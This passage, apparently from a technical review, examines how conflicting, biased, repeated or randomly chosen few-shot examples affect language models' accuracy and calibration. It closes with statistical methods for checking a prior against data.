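These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each rests on four points and almost any two declining curves would correlate well. The errors on individual tasks were also large. The root-mean-square error in the relation score was 0.583 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.511 for Qwen3.5-397B, about the same as DeepSeek-V3.2's 0.516. But DeepSeek-V3.2's errors did not cancel when averaged over tasks. Its average score with names was 0.40 lower than predicted, while the other four models' averages were within 0.10 of the predictions.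 DeepSeek-V3.2 had little prior to lose, and it moved towards the contradicting examples faster with names than without them, which a prior alone can't explain.

The small updates are a bigger problem for a Bayesian interpretation. In the fitted observers, a typical contradicting example multiplied the odds of the exchanged formula by only 1.07 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and by 1.58 for GPT-5.2, the highest of the five. The numbers in the examples were exact, and the two formulas gave values that differed by a factor of at least 1.25 for each contradicting example, so a forecaster who considered only these two formulas and trusted the numbers would need just one such example to choose between them.

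The observer matches the slow shift because its b is fitted to the models' own behaviour. The fit suggests that the models combine prior and evidence in roughly the Bayesian way, but not that they give the evidence the right weight. A model might reasonably allow for errors in the data or for other formulas, as GPT-4 would also have to do with altered addition. Still, the small updates resemble those that Imran and colleagues measured, and Filbry and colleagues found that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update in context.

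The observer also assumes that a prediction between the two formulas' answers means the model gives some weight to each formula, but a model could assign a high probability to an in-between number. Ma and colleagues recorded only the models' predictions, not their probabilities.

### Random and flipped labels

Earlier experiments created conflict by changing the examples' labels. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels with random ones in prompts with 16 examples. Across six models, each used in two ways, this generally lowered performance by no more than five percentage points. They concluded that examples help mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text and the format. However, random labels are a weak test of conflict because they don't consistently support any other rule.

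*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) tested how models respond to contradictory examples by flipping every label in prompts with 16 examples per class. It scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the flipped labels would score below 50%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly adopted the new rule. The original GPT-3 models fell only to about chance. Google's PaLM went as low as 31%, but its instruction-tuned versions stayed at or above chance, which suggests that tuning made them rely more on what they had already learned.

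Later tests on smaller models give mixed results. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open-weight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Given eight examples with flipped labels, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the flipped label for 52.6% of film reviews in SST-2. One flipped example lowered its accuracy on sentiment tasks by 5 to 10 percentage points, and eight lowered it by more than 40.

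Krishna Kumar concludes that small models cannot override the meaning of labels, partly because no answer was both correct and consistent with the flipped examples. No answer could be, since a flipped label always differs from the true one. The 52.6% figure is more informative, and it places the model about halfway between its prior and its examples. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), all the models tested, including some that are not transformers, learned flipped labels on tasks where the answer depends on the text in the prompt.

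Examples can also override a prior. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) tested six models that were given eight examples with the same label, such as "dog", and then an item with a different correct label, such as a cat. None scored above 12%, though they scored 51% to 86% when the labels were shuffled. Eight identical labels are good evidence for the rule "always answer dog", so this result doesn't necessarily show faulty updating. The number of examples needed to override a prior depends on which alternative rule they support.

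### Experiments that record probabilities

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) tested LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*. For every number of examples that fitted in the prompt, they measured the probability the model gave to the label implied by the prompt's rule, and the entropy of its prediction. Random labels lowered the probability of the correct label much more visibly than they lowered accuracy, which may be why Min and colleagues saw so little effect.

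In the plots by Kossen and colleagues, the larger models predicted flipped labels better than chance, but the entropy of their predictions levelled off at a higher value than with ordinary labels. On SST-2, at the longest prompts, LLaMA-2-7B's entropy was 0.52 higher with flipped labels. Entropy can't be negative, so the entropy with flipped labels was at least 0.52. If these figures use natural logarithms, the model's mean confidence in its chosen label was at most 0.79. For LLaMA-2-70B, the difference was only 0.17, which would allow a mean confidence of up to 0.96.

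Conflict therefore lowered confidence in these models. Kossen and colleagues report accuracy but don't compare it with confidence, so the drop could have been too small or too large to match accuracy. They didn't test models tuned with human feedback. They also found that when the labels switched between ordinary and flipped partway through a prompt, predictions favoured whichever rule came last. That matches the forgetting of early coin flips described in the last section.

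Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, permuted the meanings of three sentiment labels for financial news and recorded the probability of the relabelled answer. Their five main tasks used examples that led a model to answer yes-or-no questions as a particular persona would. On those five tasks, a fitted Bayesian model's predictions for held-out data had an average correlation of 0.98 with the observed probabilities. The fitted model raises the number of examples N to the power 1 − α before adding up the evidence, so later examples count for less. If α were 0.5, 16 examples would count only four times as much as one. Bayes' rule gives independent examples equal weight, so the close fit again depends on an adjustment to match the models' behaviour. The average probability of one label also doesn't measure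 whether confidence matches accuracy.

*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that conflicting examples raised the average entropy of the tokens in Qwen3-4B's written reasoning from 0.095 to 0.116 nats (units of entropy based on the natural logarithm). These figures do not measure the entropy of the model's final answer.

*Confident but Conflicted* (2026) measures how widely models spread their probability over possible stances on disputed topics before and after they read conflicting evidence. The scale runs from 0 (certain) to 1 (evenly spread). For a Llama model, the spread rose from near 0 to between 0.18 and 0.34 on genetically modified food, keto diets and ice baths, but fell from 0.56 to 0.33 on stretching. The fall may be reasonable, because evidence can make an undecided forecaster more certain. We would need to know the right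 answer, or the right posterior, to judge either change.

### Common words as a fallback

A language model also has a simpler prior, which is how often each word occurs. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, measured how strongly this prior affects each prediction. They split the prediction into two factors:

p(word | context) ∝ (word frequency)^λ × (support from the context)

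The exponent λ measures how strongly the model relies on word frequency. If one label is four times as common in ordinary text as another, it has a fourfold advantage at λ = 1, a twofold advantage at λ = 0.5, and no advantage at λ = 0.

Liu and colleagues tracked λ through Wikipedia passages. In Llama models, it started high, fell quickly as the amount of coherent text grew, and then levelled off, generally at a lower value in larger models. When they shuffled the words of each passage, λ stayed high, so the decline depends on the information in the text, not its length. When they switched to a second article after 100 or 200 tokens, λ jumped at the switch and fell again as the second article continued.

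The model's reliance on its prior varies, which ordinary Bayesian updating doesn't allow. In Ma and colleagues' observer, by contrast, the prior keeps its full strength and the evidence gradually outweighs it.

The boundaries between examples in a few-shot prompt might have the same effect. If λ rises there, common label words could get extra probability when there are few examples, even if all the labels are correct. Liu and colleagues did not test this, but they did show that λ affects answers. Multiplying it by 0.65 removed 14.3% of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's errors on school mathematics problems when the prompt had eight worked examples. In a wider test, seven of the nine models showed no statistically significant gain, and the researchers measured accuracy, not calibration.

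### What confidence should do under conflict

Ma and colleagues' observer gives an idea of how confidence would change if a model's probabilities followed its fitted beliefs. For Gemini 3 Flash, the median prior probability of the named formula was 0.92, and the median contradicting example multiplied the odds of the exchanged one by 1.52. If the exchanged formula is right, then:

| Contradicting examples | Probability of named formula | Chosen formula | Confidence | Gap from accuracy |
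|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | Named (wrong) | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.83 | Named (wrong) | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.68 | Named (wrong) | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 6 | 0.48 | Exchanged (right) | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 8 | 0.29 | Exchanged (right) | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 12 | 0.07 | Exchanged (right) | 0.93 | 0.07 |

Confidence should fall to about a half as the observer switches from one formula to the other, and then rise again. A model that jumped from high confidence in one formula to high confidence in the other could give the same answers but be much worse calibrated. An experiment that records only answers would not detect the difference.

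The gap in the last column always equals the probability of the named formula, so it only shrinks, as it did for the single wrong belief about a coin. This kind of conflict does not produce the early rise in calibration error that Zhang and colleagues found in LLaMA.

Researchers could test confidence directly by turning the beam task into a choice between two deflections, one from each formula. They would vary the number of examples from zero to about 20 and use examples that support the names, contradict them or omit them. For each prompt, they would record the probability of both options, before and after rescaling, and whether the more probable one was right. They could then calculate accuracy, mean confidence, ECE and the Brier score for each number of examples.

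The test would also need a fixed rule for what counts as right, because the formula in the examples and the one in the textbook can give different answers. It should mix prompts that contradict the names with prompts that support them, because even a model with a sensible prior would look overconfident if every prompt contradicted the names. If one prompt in ten contradicted them and the researchers told the model so, they could calculate the correct probability after each example and compare the model's confidence with it.

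## Causes of miscalibration that need no conflict

Confidence can be unreliable in a few-shot prompt even if the examples agree with everything the model has learned. The model may favour certain labels, count the same evidence twice, or become accurate before it becomes confident. The set of examples may also be unlucky, or part of the calibration error may come from how researchers measure it. These causes should produce different errors, so the data can help distinguish them from prior-data conflict.

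### Bias towards particular labels

Zhao and colleagues found three biases in GPT-3:

- **Majority-label bias:** the model favours labels that are frequent in the prompt. With one example, only one label is there to repeat. The smallest GPT-3 they tested got 36.0% right on DBPedia, a task with 14 topics, when it had no examples and 25.9% when it had one.
- **Recency bias:** the model favours labels near the end of the prompt. After three positive film reviews and then a negative one, it called nearly 90% of new reviews negative.
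- **Common-token bias:** the model favours words that are common in its pretraining text. On DBPedia, where all topics are equally frequent, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

Majority-label bias can be reasonable when the examples are a random sample, because their labels are then evidence of how common each label is. A Bayesian who starts with a Beta(1, 1) prior and sees one positive label would give the next label a 67% chance of being positive. Favoring the majority label becomes an error when the test set is balanced by design. Recency bias is harder to defend, since the order of the examples carries no information.

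Zhao and colleagues' content-free correction divides each label's probability for a real item by its probability for a meaningless one. In the first section's example, "N/A" got 61.8% for Positive and so 38.2% for Negative. Suppose a real review gets 60% for Positive:

1. Dividing gives 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.971 for Positive and 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.047 for Negative.
2. Rescaled to sum to one, these are 0.48 and 0.52, so the prediction changes to Negative.

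A review that started at 90% Positive would still be Positive after the correction, at 85%.

A label bias affects calibration. With the same numbers, if the corrected probabilities are exactly right, answers given with 80% uncorrected confidence are right 71% of the time when positive and 87% of the time when negative. ECE puts both kinds of answer in the same bin. If they are equally common there, the bin's accuracy is 79% and the two errors almost cancel, so ECE can be low even when the label bias is strong.

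Later work confirms that these biases persist but finds the correction unreliable. In *Beyond Performance*, Reif and Schwartz (2024) tested ten models on 279 tasks and measured how much accuracy varied across labels, as the standard deviation divided by overall accuracy. This ratio was 0.6 or more with two examples or none and about 0.4 with eight, and adding examples beyond eight barely reduced it. The content-free correction gave little or no improvement and made the bias considerably worse in instruction-tuned models.

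Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) found in *RBCorr* that the correction works better with fewer labels. For the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, it raised accuracy by 6.6 to 11.8 percentage points on yes-or-no tasks but lowered it by 9.5 to 14.0 points on questions with four options. Estimating the bias from the model's average log probabilities on 100 real questions worked better, raising accuracy from 59% to 88% on one reading-comprehension task. But an estimate made with one prompt format kept most of its benefit in another only about 10% of the time. A bias measured with one example may therefore poorly predict the bias with eight.

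In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, Guo and Yuan (2026) tested five models with 8 to 9 billion weights on prompts that contained both labels equally often. With eight examples, the models gave the same answer to nearly every question in 45 of 86 combinations of model and label pair. The content-free correction fixed 16 of these. Subtracting the model's average preference over the test questions rebalanced all 45 and restored accuracy in 36. When one label word was much more common than the other, the model favoured the common one in only 7 of 14 cases, so word frequency doesn't explain these preferences well.

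Their prompts may make the problem look worse than it usually is. Llama-3-8B scored about 50% on SST-2 film reviews, but in experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the older LLaMA-7B scored 95.4% with eight examples.

The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) finds weaker majority and recency effects in larger and instruction-tuned models. In *BiasICL* (2025), however, models diagnosing disease from medical images gave more positive diagnoses as the share of positive examples rose, and the relationship was almost linear. Examples can also replace one bias with another. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023), LLaMA-30B was biased against option C with no examples and towards it with five.

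Majority-label bias should be worst with one example and then fade. If researchers draw examples at random from two equally common labels, the chance that they all have the same label is 100% with one example, 50% with two, 12.5% with four and 0.8% with eight. This fading bias would make calibration error rise and then fall, but a strong bias towards the one label shown would also lower accuracy. LLaMA-30B's accuracy on SST-2 instead rose to 93% with the first example, so majority-label bias can't be the main cause there.

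### Evidence counted more than once

A second copy of an example contains no new information about the task. A learner that updates on the copy as if it were independent evidence makes an error that *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) calls correlation neglect.

In the first section's coin example, the learner forecast heads with 62% probability after one head and 89% after eight. If a record lists a single head eight times, a learner that treats the copies as separate flips forecasts 89% instead of 62%. It is overconfident by 27 percentage points, even though its prior is right.

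Partly overlapping examples cause a milder version of the problem. If n measurements each have a correlation of ρ with the others, their average is only as precise as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent measurements. With a correlation of 0.5, eight measurements are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones.

Zhang and colleagues tested repetition with LLaMA-7B on SST-2. They repeated either a whole example, including its label, or only the review, with its label given once at the end.

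| Prompt | Measure | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different examples | Accuracy | 0.740 | 0.877 | 0.917 | 0.954 |
| | ECE | 0.098 | 0.132 | 0.108 | 0.064 |
| Whole example repeated | Accuracy | 0.740 | 0.693 | 0.801 | 0.820 |
| | ECE | 0.098 | 0.155 | 0.117 | 0.111 |
| Only the review repeated | Accuracy | 0.740 | 0.668 | 0.657 | 0.607 |
| | ECE | 0.098 | 0.208 | 0.220 | 0.219 |

Eight copies of a whole example gave lower accuracy and higher ECE than eight different examples. Repeating only the review was even worse, but it also breaks the pattern of one label per review, so it is a poor test of overcounting.

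Overcounting alone doesn't explain the results for whole examples. If it did, ECE would grow with the number of copies, but ECE fell from 0.155 with two copies to 0.111 with eight. Accuracy rose over the same range, although the copies added no information about film reviews. Zhang and colleagues don't report confidence for this test, so we can't tell whether the model was overconfident.

The rise in ECE from one example to two is also doubtful. The paper's main results for the same model and task show a one-shot accuracy of 0.799 and an ECE of 0.142, not 0.740 and 0.098. If the main figures are right, ECE fell each time different examples were added and rose only slightly, from 0.142 to 0.155, when the same example was repeated once.

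A simpler reason that repetition raises confidence is that models copy repeated text. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) repeated the sentence "Answer is A" in a prompt for LLaMA-7B. The probability of "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. They also found that the more often a word has appeared in a Wikipedia passage, the more likely it is to appear again. Copying therefore helps a model predict ordinary text, but it also makes the model too confident in a label that the prompt happens to repeat.

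Other evidence suggests that models discount extra examples to some extent. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced how three models with 3 to 4 billion weights use labelled examples. The models rely on attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. One head gave 18% of its attention to the relevant labels when there were six and 19% when there were nine, so additional examples mostly divided a fixed amount of attention. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that models seem sensitive to some forms of dependence between sources. Real models probably overcount less than the learner in the coin example.

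### Accuracy that rises faster than confidence

The Bayesian forecaster that allowed for unrelated labels always chose the right label after one example but needed several more to become confident.

A model could also lag in this way without doing Bayesian inference. It can learn from the examples which words count as answers and how to lay them out. Yan and colleagues replaced the questions and answer options in LLaMA-65B's examples with meaningless text but kept the option letters and the word "Answer:". The model still answered only with the letters A to D. So even uninformative examples can teach a model the format, but it may need better evidence to choose between the labels.

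Gao and Gao provide some direct evidence of how quickly a preference develops. They labelled sentences with invented words such as "foo" and "bar", so the models had to learn the labels' meanings from the prompt. The models produced the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class, 60% to 80% with two and 96% with six. Some early attention heads detect whether any label has appeared twice. Without that signal, later heads mostly attend to the start of the prompt instead of the labels.

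With six examples per class, one of the models gave the right label average log odds of only 0.68, equivalent to a probability of 66%. If the 96% accuracy also applies to those prompts, the model was very underconfident. Part of the reason may be 24 heads that counteract recency bias by suppressing the latest label. Disabling them raised the log odds by 1.39, enough to raise a probability of 66% to 89%, but left the model biased towards the latest label. Gao and Gao didn't measure calibration. Familiar labels such as "positive" should need fewer examples.

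LLaMA-30B's confidence lagged on one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks but not on another:

| Task | Measure | 1 example | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB | Accuracy | 0.696 | 0.814 | 0.796 |
| | Mean confidence | 0.566 | 0.629 | 0.577 |
| AGNews | Accuracy | 0.830 | 0.821 | 0.855 |
| | Mean confidence | 0.821 | 0.819 | 0.865 |

On CB, the gap between accuracy and confidence grew from 0.13 to 0.22, so it had not begun to close by the eighth example. If these figures are right, the main table's eight-shot ECE of 0.181 must be wrong, because ECE can't be smaller than the gap. The appendix's value of 0.359 is possible. If the confidences are raw, rescaling them would shrink the gap, but it would not remove any part caused by a weak preference between labels.

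### The luck of the draw

With few examples, a model's answers can depend heavily on which examples it gets and in what order. Zhao and colleagues gave a small version of GPT-3 one negative and one positive review as examples. Its accuracy was 88.5% when the positive review came last and 51.3% when the negative review came last. With four examples, accuracy ranged from 54.3% to 93.4% depending on the order.

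The order of the examples has a smaller effect in newer models with longer prompts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested 15 models, including GPT-5 nano, on prompts with 8 to 28 examples. Accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points when the examples were reordered and 2.3 when they were replaced. They didn't test prompts with one to four examples, where we would expect the largest effects. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) reports that sensitivity to order shrinks with more examples on ordinary tasks but not on reasoning tasks. Checking the examples for mistakes isn't enough to avoid a bad set of examples. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, found that rewording examples could lower accuracy even though they remained correct.

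These studies measured accuracy, but confidence varies too. When Gao and Gao reordered the examples, the average preference for the right label didn't change, but the log odds moved by more than 1 on half the prompts. An increase of 1 raises a 50% forecast to 73%.

Random variation in which examples the model is given can cause miscalibration even if it has no consistent direction. Suppose a review is equally likely to be positive or negative, but the examples move the model's forecast to 60% or 40% positive. Either way, the model is 60% confident in the label it chooses and right half the time, so it is overconfident. If the correct forecast is 80% and the examples move it to 90% or 70% equally often, mean confidence is correct but the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.10.

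LLaMA-2-7B's results on AGNews look like this kind of variation. Its mean ECE over ten repeats was 0.037 with one example (standard deviation 0.012), 0.074 with two (0.083) and 0.053 with eight (0.011). The spread at two examples is so wide that a few bad draws could account for the whole rise there.

The random choice of examples may have mattered more than Zhang and colleagues' description suggests. LLaMA-30B's one-shot accuracy on CB had a standard deviation of 0.304 across ten repeats, about five times the most that drawing a new example for each of the 56 items could produce. Each repeat probably used the same example for every item, in which case the ten repeats tested only ten examples.

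### Upward bias in ECE

As the second section explained, chance alone gives a perfectly calibrated model a positive ECE, a problem that *V-ECE* (2026) also notes. The size of this error follows from the spread of a bin's accuracy:

1. With n answers spread evenly over B bins, each bin has n / B answers. If their true accuracy is a, the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of √(a(1 − a)B / n).
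2. The average absolute value of a bell-shaped error is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times its standard deviation.
3. Every bin has the same expected gap, so expected ECE is about 0.8 × √(a(1 − a)B / n).

Using ten bins instead of one multiplies the error by √10, or about 3.2, and quadrupling the number of answers halves it. With ten bins and an accuracy of 93%, a researcher would need about 4,200 answers to reduce the error to 0.01.

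This bias can rise and then fall as examples are added. On 300 answers, a calibrated model with LLaMA-30B's zero-shot accuracy on SST-2 would have an ECE of 0.02 if all its confidences fell in one bin. With LLaMA-30B's one-shot accuracy and confidences spread over ten bins, its ECE would be 0.04. With LLaMA-30B's eight-shot accuracy, it would be 0.03, or less if most confidences were close to 1. These changes are much smaller than the rise and fall in LLaMA-30B's actual ECE.

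*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proposes subtracting an estimate of the bias, which helps most with many bins or few answers. It warns that the bias can differ between models, so comparing them on the same test set isn't necessarily fair. ECE can also be too low. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) explains that with unlimited data, binning underestimates calibration error because opposite errors within a bin cancel, as happens with the label bias above. Using fewer bins reduces the chance error but allows more cancelling.

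### What each cause predicts

The most direct explanation of LLaMA-30B's results on SST-2 is that its confidence lags behind its accuracy. The overconfidence on Commonsense QA needs another explanation. In the table, "swapping" means replacing examples with other correct ones from the same task.

| Cause | Sign of the error | Course as examples are added | Effect of swapping or reordering |
|---|---|---|---|
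| Label bias | Too confident in favoured labels, not confident enough in others | Often largest with one example, then shrinks but may persist | Large if it changes the mix of labels or the last label |
| Evidence counted twice | Overconfidence | Grows with the number of copies | Swapping copies for new examples removes it; reordering has no effect |
| Confidence lags behind accuracy | Underconfidence | Rises with the first examples, then falls | Little effect |
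| Luck of the draw | Overconfidence near even odds, otherwise either | Absent with no examples, largest with few | Large for one prompt, small on average over many |
| Bias in ECE | None, since ECE ignores direction | Can rise slightly and fall; shrinks with a larger test set | Only chance differences |
| Prior-data conflict, one wrong belief | Overconfidence in the wrong answer, then underconfidence in the right one | Falls steadily | Little effect from swapping, none from reordering |
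| Prior-data conflict, a few separate candidate tasks | Overconfidence while a wrong task leads | Can rise, then falls if the right task is among the candidates | Swapping matters if it changes which task leads; reordering has no effect |

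## How statisticians check a prior against data, and how to check a prompt

When a prior and the data disagree, Bayes' rule averages them, and the result can look as certain as if they had agreed. Suppose a forecaster's prior for an unknown number θ is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0, 1). The forecaster measures θ once, with noise of variance 1, and gets 3. The update goes as follows:

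1. The precision of a source is 1 divided by its variance. The prior and the measurement each have a precision of 1, so the posterior has a precision of 2 and a variance of 0.5.
2. The posterior mean is the average of 0 and 3 weighted by precision, which is 1.5.
3. The middle 95% of the posterior runs from 0.11 to 2.89 (1.5 ± 1.96 × √0.5).

This interval contains neither the prior mean nor the measurement. If the measurement had been 0, equal to the prior mean, the interval would have run from −1.39 to 1.39, which is just as wide. Step 1 doesn't use the measured value, so a disagreement between the prior and the measurement can't make this forecaster less certain.

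The harm depends on the true value of θ. If the forecaster repeats the exercise with fresh measurements, its 95% intervals contain θ only 41% of the time when θ is 3, but 99% of the time when θ is 0. Averaged over values of θ drawn from the prior, the intervals contain θ 95% of the time, because a Bayesian with the right prior is calibrated on average.

### Box's predictive check

A prior also implies a forecast of the data. If θ comes from N(0, 1) and the noise adds a variance of 1, the measurement comes from N(0, 2), which statisticians call the prior predictive distribution. Box (1980), in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness*, proposed checking whether the actual data are improbable under this distribution. The check's p-value is

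p = P(m(Y) ≤ m(y))

where m is the prior predictive density, y is the actual data and Y is a fresh draw from the prior predictive distribution. In the example, 3 is 3/√2 = 2.12 standard deviations from 0, so p = 0.034. If the prior and the noise model were both right, data this surprising would turn up about one time in 30.

The posterior alone can't give this warning. In the coin example in the first section, Bayes' rule divided 0.40 and 0.18 by their sum, 0.58, which was the prior predictive probability of heads. Dividing by that sum removes it from the posterior. *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics* (Box, 1982) therefore separates estimation, which uses the posterior, from criticism, which uses the predictive distribution.

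Box illustrates this with ten trials and a Beta(4, 16) prior, which has a mean success rate of 0.2. Three successes raise no concern. (Box gives p = 0.42, although the formula gives 0.49.) With eight successes, p = 0.0013. The posterior mean is 0.40, far from both the prior's 0.2 and the observed 0.8, but the posterior's standard deviation is only 0.09.

Comparing several models by their posterior probabilities doesn't replace the check. In another of Box's examples, three candidate models have posterior probabilities of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998. A fourth model that nobody considered fits the data a thousand times better than those three together. Including it would cut the third model's probability from 0.998 to about 0.001.

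Statisticians judge the distance between prior and data against the spread of the prior, so a large distance isn't always a conflict. In *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*, Bailey and Box (1980) give an example with a prior mean of 2 and ten observations that average 4.2. The difference is about nine times the standard error of that average. But the prior is so vague about the mean that the difference comes to only 0.99 on the scale of the check, which is unremarkable.

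### Separating a bad prior from a bad data model

Data can be surprising because the prior is wrong or because the model of how data arise is wrong. In *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, Evans and Moshonov (2006) use the term "prior-data conflict" only when the data model is sound but the prior favours parameter values that make the data surprising. They check the data model first, and look for conflict only if the model passes, because more data eventually overcome a bad prior but can't repair a bad data model.

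Evans and Moshonov's check for conflict between the prior and the data uses a sufficient statistic, a summary of the data that keeps everything relevant to the parameter. For coin tosses with a fixed rate of heads, the number of heads is sufficient. Ten heads followed by ten tails give the same information about a fixed rate as any other sequence with ten of each. The order does suggest that the rate changed, but that is a problem with the data model. Evans and Moshonov prove that, once the sufficient statistic is known, the probabilities of the remaining details don't depend on the prior, so those details are not evidence about whether the prior is wrong.

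Box's formula can mislead if a statistician applies it to the full data. Take 20 tosses with ten heads and a prior that treats every rate of heads as equally likely:

1. Under this prior, each number of heads from 0 to 20 has a probability of 1/21.
2. There are 184,756 different sequences with ten heads and only one with 20, so any particular ten-head sequence is far less probable than 20 heads in a row.
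3. The ten-head sequences are individually the least probable of all, and together they have a probability of 1/21 = 0.048.

The check on the full sequence therefore indicates a conflict at the 5% level, even though the prior doesn't favour any rate. A check on the number of heads gives p = 1, because every number is equally probable. Evans and Jang (2011) also show in *A limit result for the prior predictive applied to checking for prior-data conflict* that using the full data is not an appropriate way to check a prior. Box's own example with ten trials avoids the problem by using the number of successes.

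As data accumulate, evidence of a conflict grows while its effect on the forecast fades. If 100 measurements of θ average 3, the p-value falls from 0.034 to 0.003, but the posterior mean is now 2.97, so the prior hardly matters. The same happens with the three-rate prior from the third section, which gave almost all its weight to rates of 0.9 and 0.1 when the true rate was 0.6:

| Labels seen | Positive | Gap between forecast and true rate | p-value |
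|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.086 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.20 | 0.018 |
| 20 | 12 | 0.03 | 0.007 |

After a single label, this forecaster's confidence is 30 percentage points too high, but the check can't detect anything because the prior makes both labels about equally probable. After five labels, the forecast is still badly wrong, and the check's result isn't significant at the 5% level. After 20, the check gives a strong warning, but by then the forecast has almost recovered.

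Evans and Moshonov suggest a separate test of whether a conflict matters, which is to compare the conclusions with those from a prior that carries no information. For a Beta(a, b) prior with a and b of at least 1, the most probable rate under the two analyses can differ by at most

(a + b − 2) / (a + b + n − 2)

after n labels. For the Beta(18, 2) prior used earlier, this limit is 0.69 with eight labels and doesn't fall to 0.05 until there are 342. A few-shot prompt rarely has enough examples for anyone to dismiss a conflict on these grounds.

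### Divergences, expansions and software

A sufficient statistic can be hard to find in a complicated model. Nott, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences*, avoid the search by measuring how far the data moved the forecaster's beliefs. One of their measures is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected log ratio of posterior to prior density, averaged over the posterior. For the prior N(0, 1) and one measurement y with unit noise, it is

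½(ln 2 − ½) + y²/8

which is 0.10 nats when y is 0 and 1.22 nats when y is 3. The average under the prior predictive distribution is 0.35. The p-value is the probability of a divergence at least as large as the actual one. Since the divergence grows with y², this is the probability that y is at least 3 in either direction, which is again 0.034.

The two checks can disagree on other data. With a uniform prior on a success rate, Evans and Moshonov's check never finds a conflict, but one version of the divergence check finds one when nearly all the trials succeed or nearly all fail. Nott and colleagues admit that this seems strange.

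Nott, Seah and colleagues (2019), in *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking*, look for particular kinds of conflict. They place the prior in a larger family with an adjustable parameter γ, where γ₀ gives the original prior, and calculate

S(y) = d/dγ log p(y | γ), evaluated at γ = γ₀

A large positive value means a small change in the prior would make the data much more probable. In the running example, let γ be the prior variance, so the data have variance 1 + γ. The derivative at γ = 1 is y²/8 − 1/4, or 0.875 when y is 3, so a wider prior would have made the measurement more probable. Comparing S with its prior predictive distribution gives the same p-value of 0.034.

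The method is more useful when a prior can be wrong in several ways. Nott and colleagues tested a common prior for regression coefficients by varying how heavy its tails were. In simulations with fewer coefficients than observations, their check often detected the wrong tails better than an existing test did, but it did worse when there were more coefficients than observations.

Software can now report several such measures at once. Penn (2026), in *bayprior*, introduces a package for clinical trials with five diagnostics, all calculated from bell-curve approximations by default. For the running example, its formulas give:

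| Diagnostic | If the measurement is 0 | If it is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Box's p-value | 1 | 0.034 |
| S-value (−log₂ p) | 0 bits | 4.9 bits |
| Surprise index (distance in prior standard deviations) | 0 | 3 |
| Divergence from prior to likelihood | 0 nats | 4.5 nats |
| Overlap of prior and likelihood | 1 | 0.32 |

Here "likelihood" means the likelihood rescaled to a bell curve around the measurement. Penn notes that the five numbers are not independent evidence, because they all depend on the distance between prior and data relative to their spreads. Penn also warns that conflict checks usually have too little statistical power to give a yes-or-no verdict, and leaves their false-alarm rates to a later paper.

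A failed check doesn't prove that the prior was a mistake. In Penn's invented cancer trial, 18 of 40 patients responded. The experts' pooled prior passed with p = 0.50, while a sceptical prior centred on a 20% response rate failed with p = 0.026. The sceptical prior was meant to test whether the trial's conclusion would hold under an unfavourable assumption, so some conflict with the data was expected.

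### Changing the prior after seeing the data

One objection to changing the prior after a failed check is that it uses the data twice. In the running example, if the forecaster moves the prior's centre to 3 and then updates on the same measurement, the posterior is N(3, 0.5). Its 95% interval is 3 ± 1.39, which is narrower than the 3 ± 1.96 that one measurement with unit noise supports, because the forecaster has in effect counted the measurement as two.

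Widening the prior does much less damage. With a prior variance of 100, the posterior is N(2.97, 0.99), which is hardly more certain than the measurement alone. For category counts, Evans, Guttman and Li (2017), in *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference with a Dirichlet prior*, recommend this kind of change, keeping the most probable values where they were and reducing the prior's weight. A statistician can also list progressively weaker priors before seeing any data and move down the list only as far as necessary, so that the data affect which prior is used but not where it is centred.

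Nott and colleagues (2019) argue that the right response to a conflict between prior and data depends on its cause. If a prior came from an earlier experiment and the check leads someone to discover that the experiment's results were misreported, correcting the prior is clearly legitimate. They see no difference in principle between revising a prior and revising a data model that fails its checks. Evans and Moshonov are more cautious. They consider simple adjustments to the prior hard to justify scientifically and prefer to collect more data where possible.

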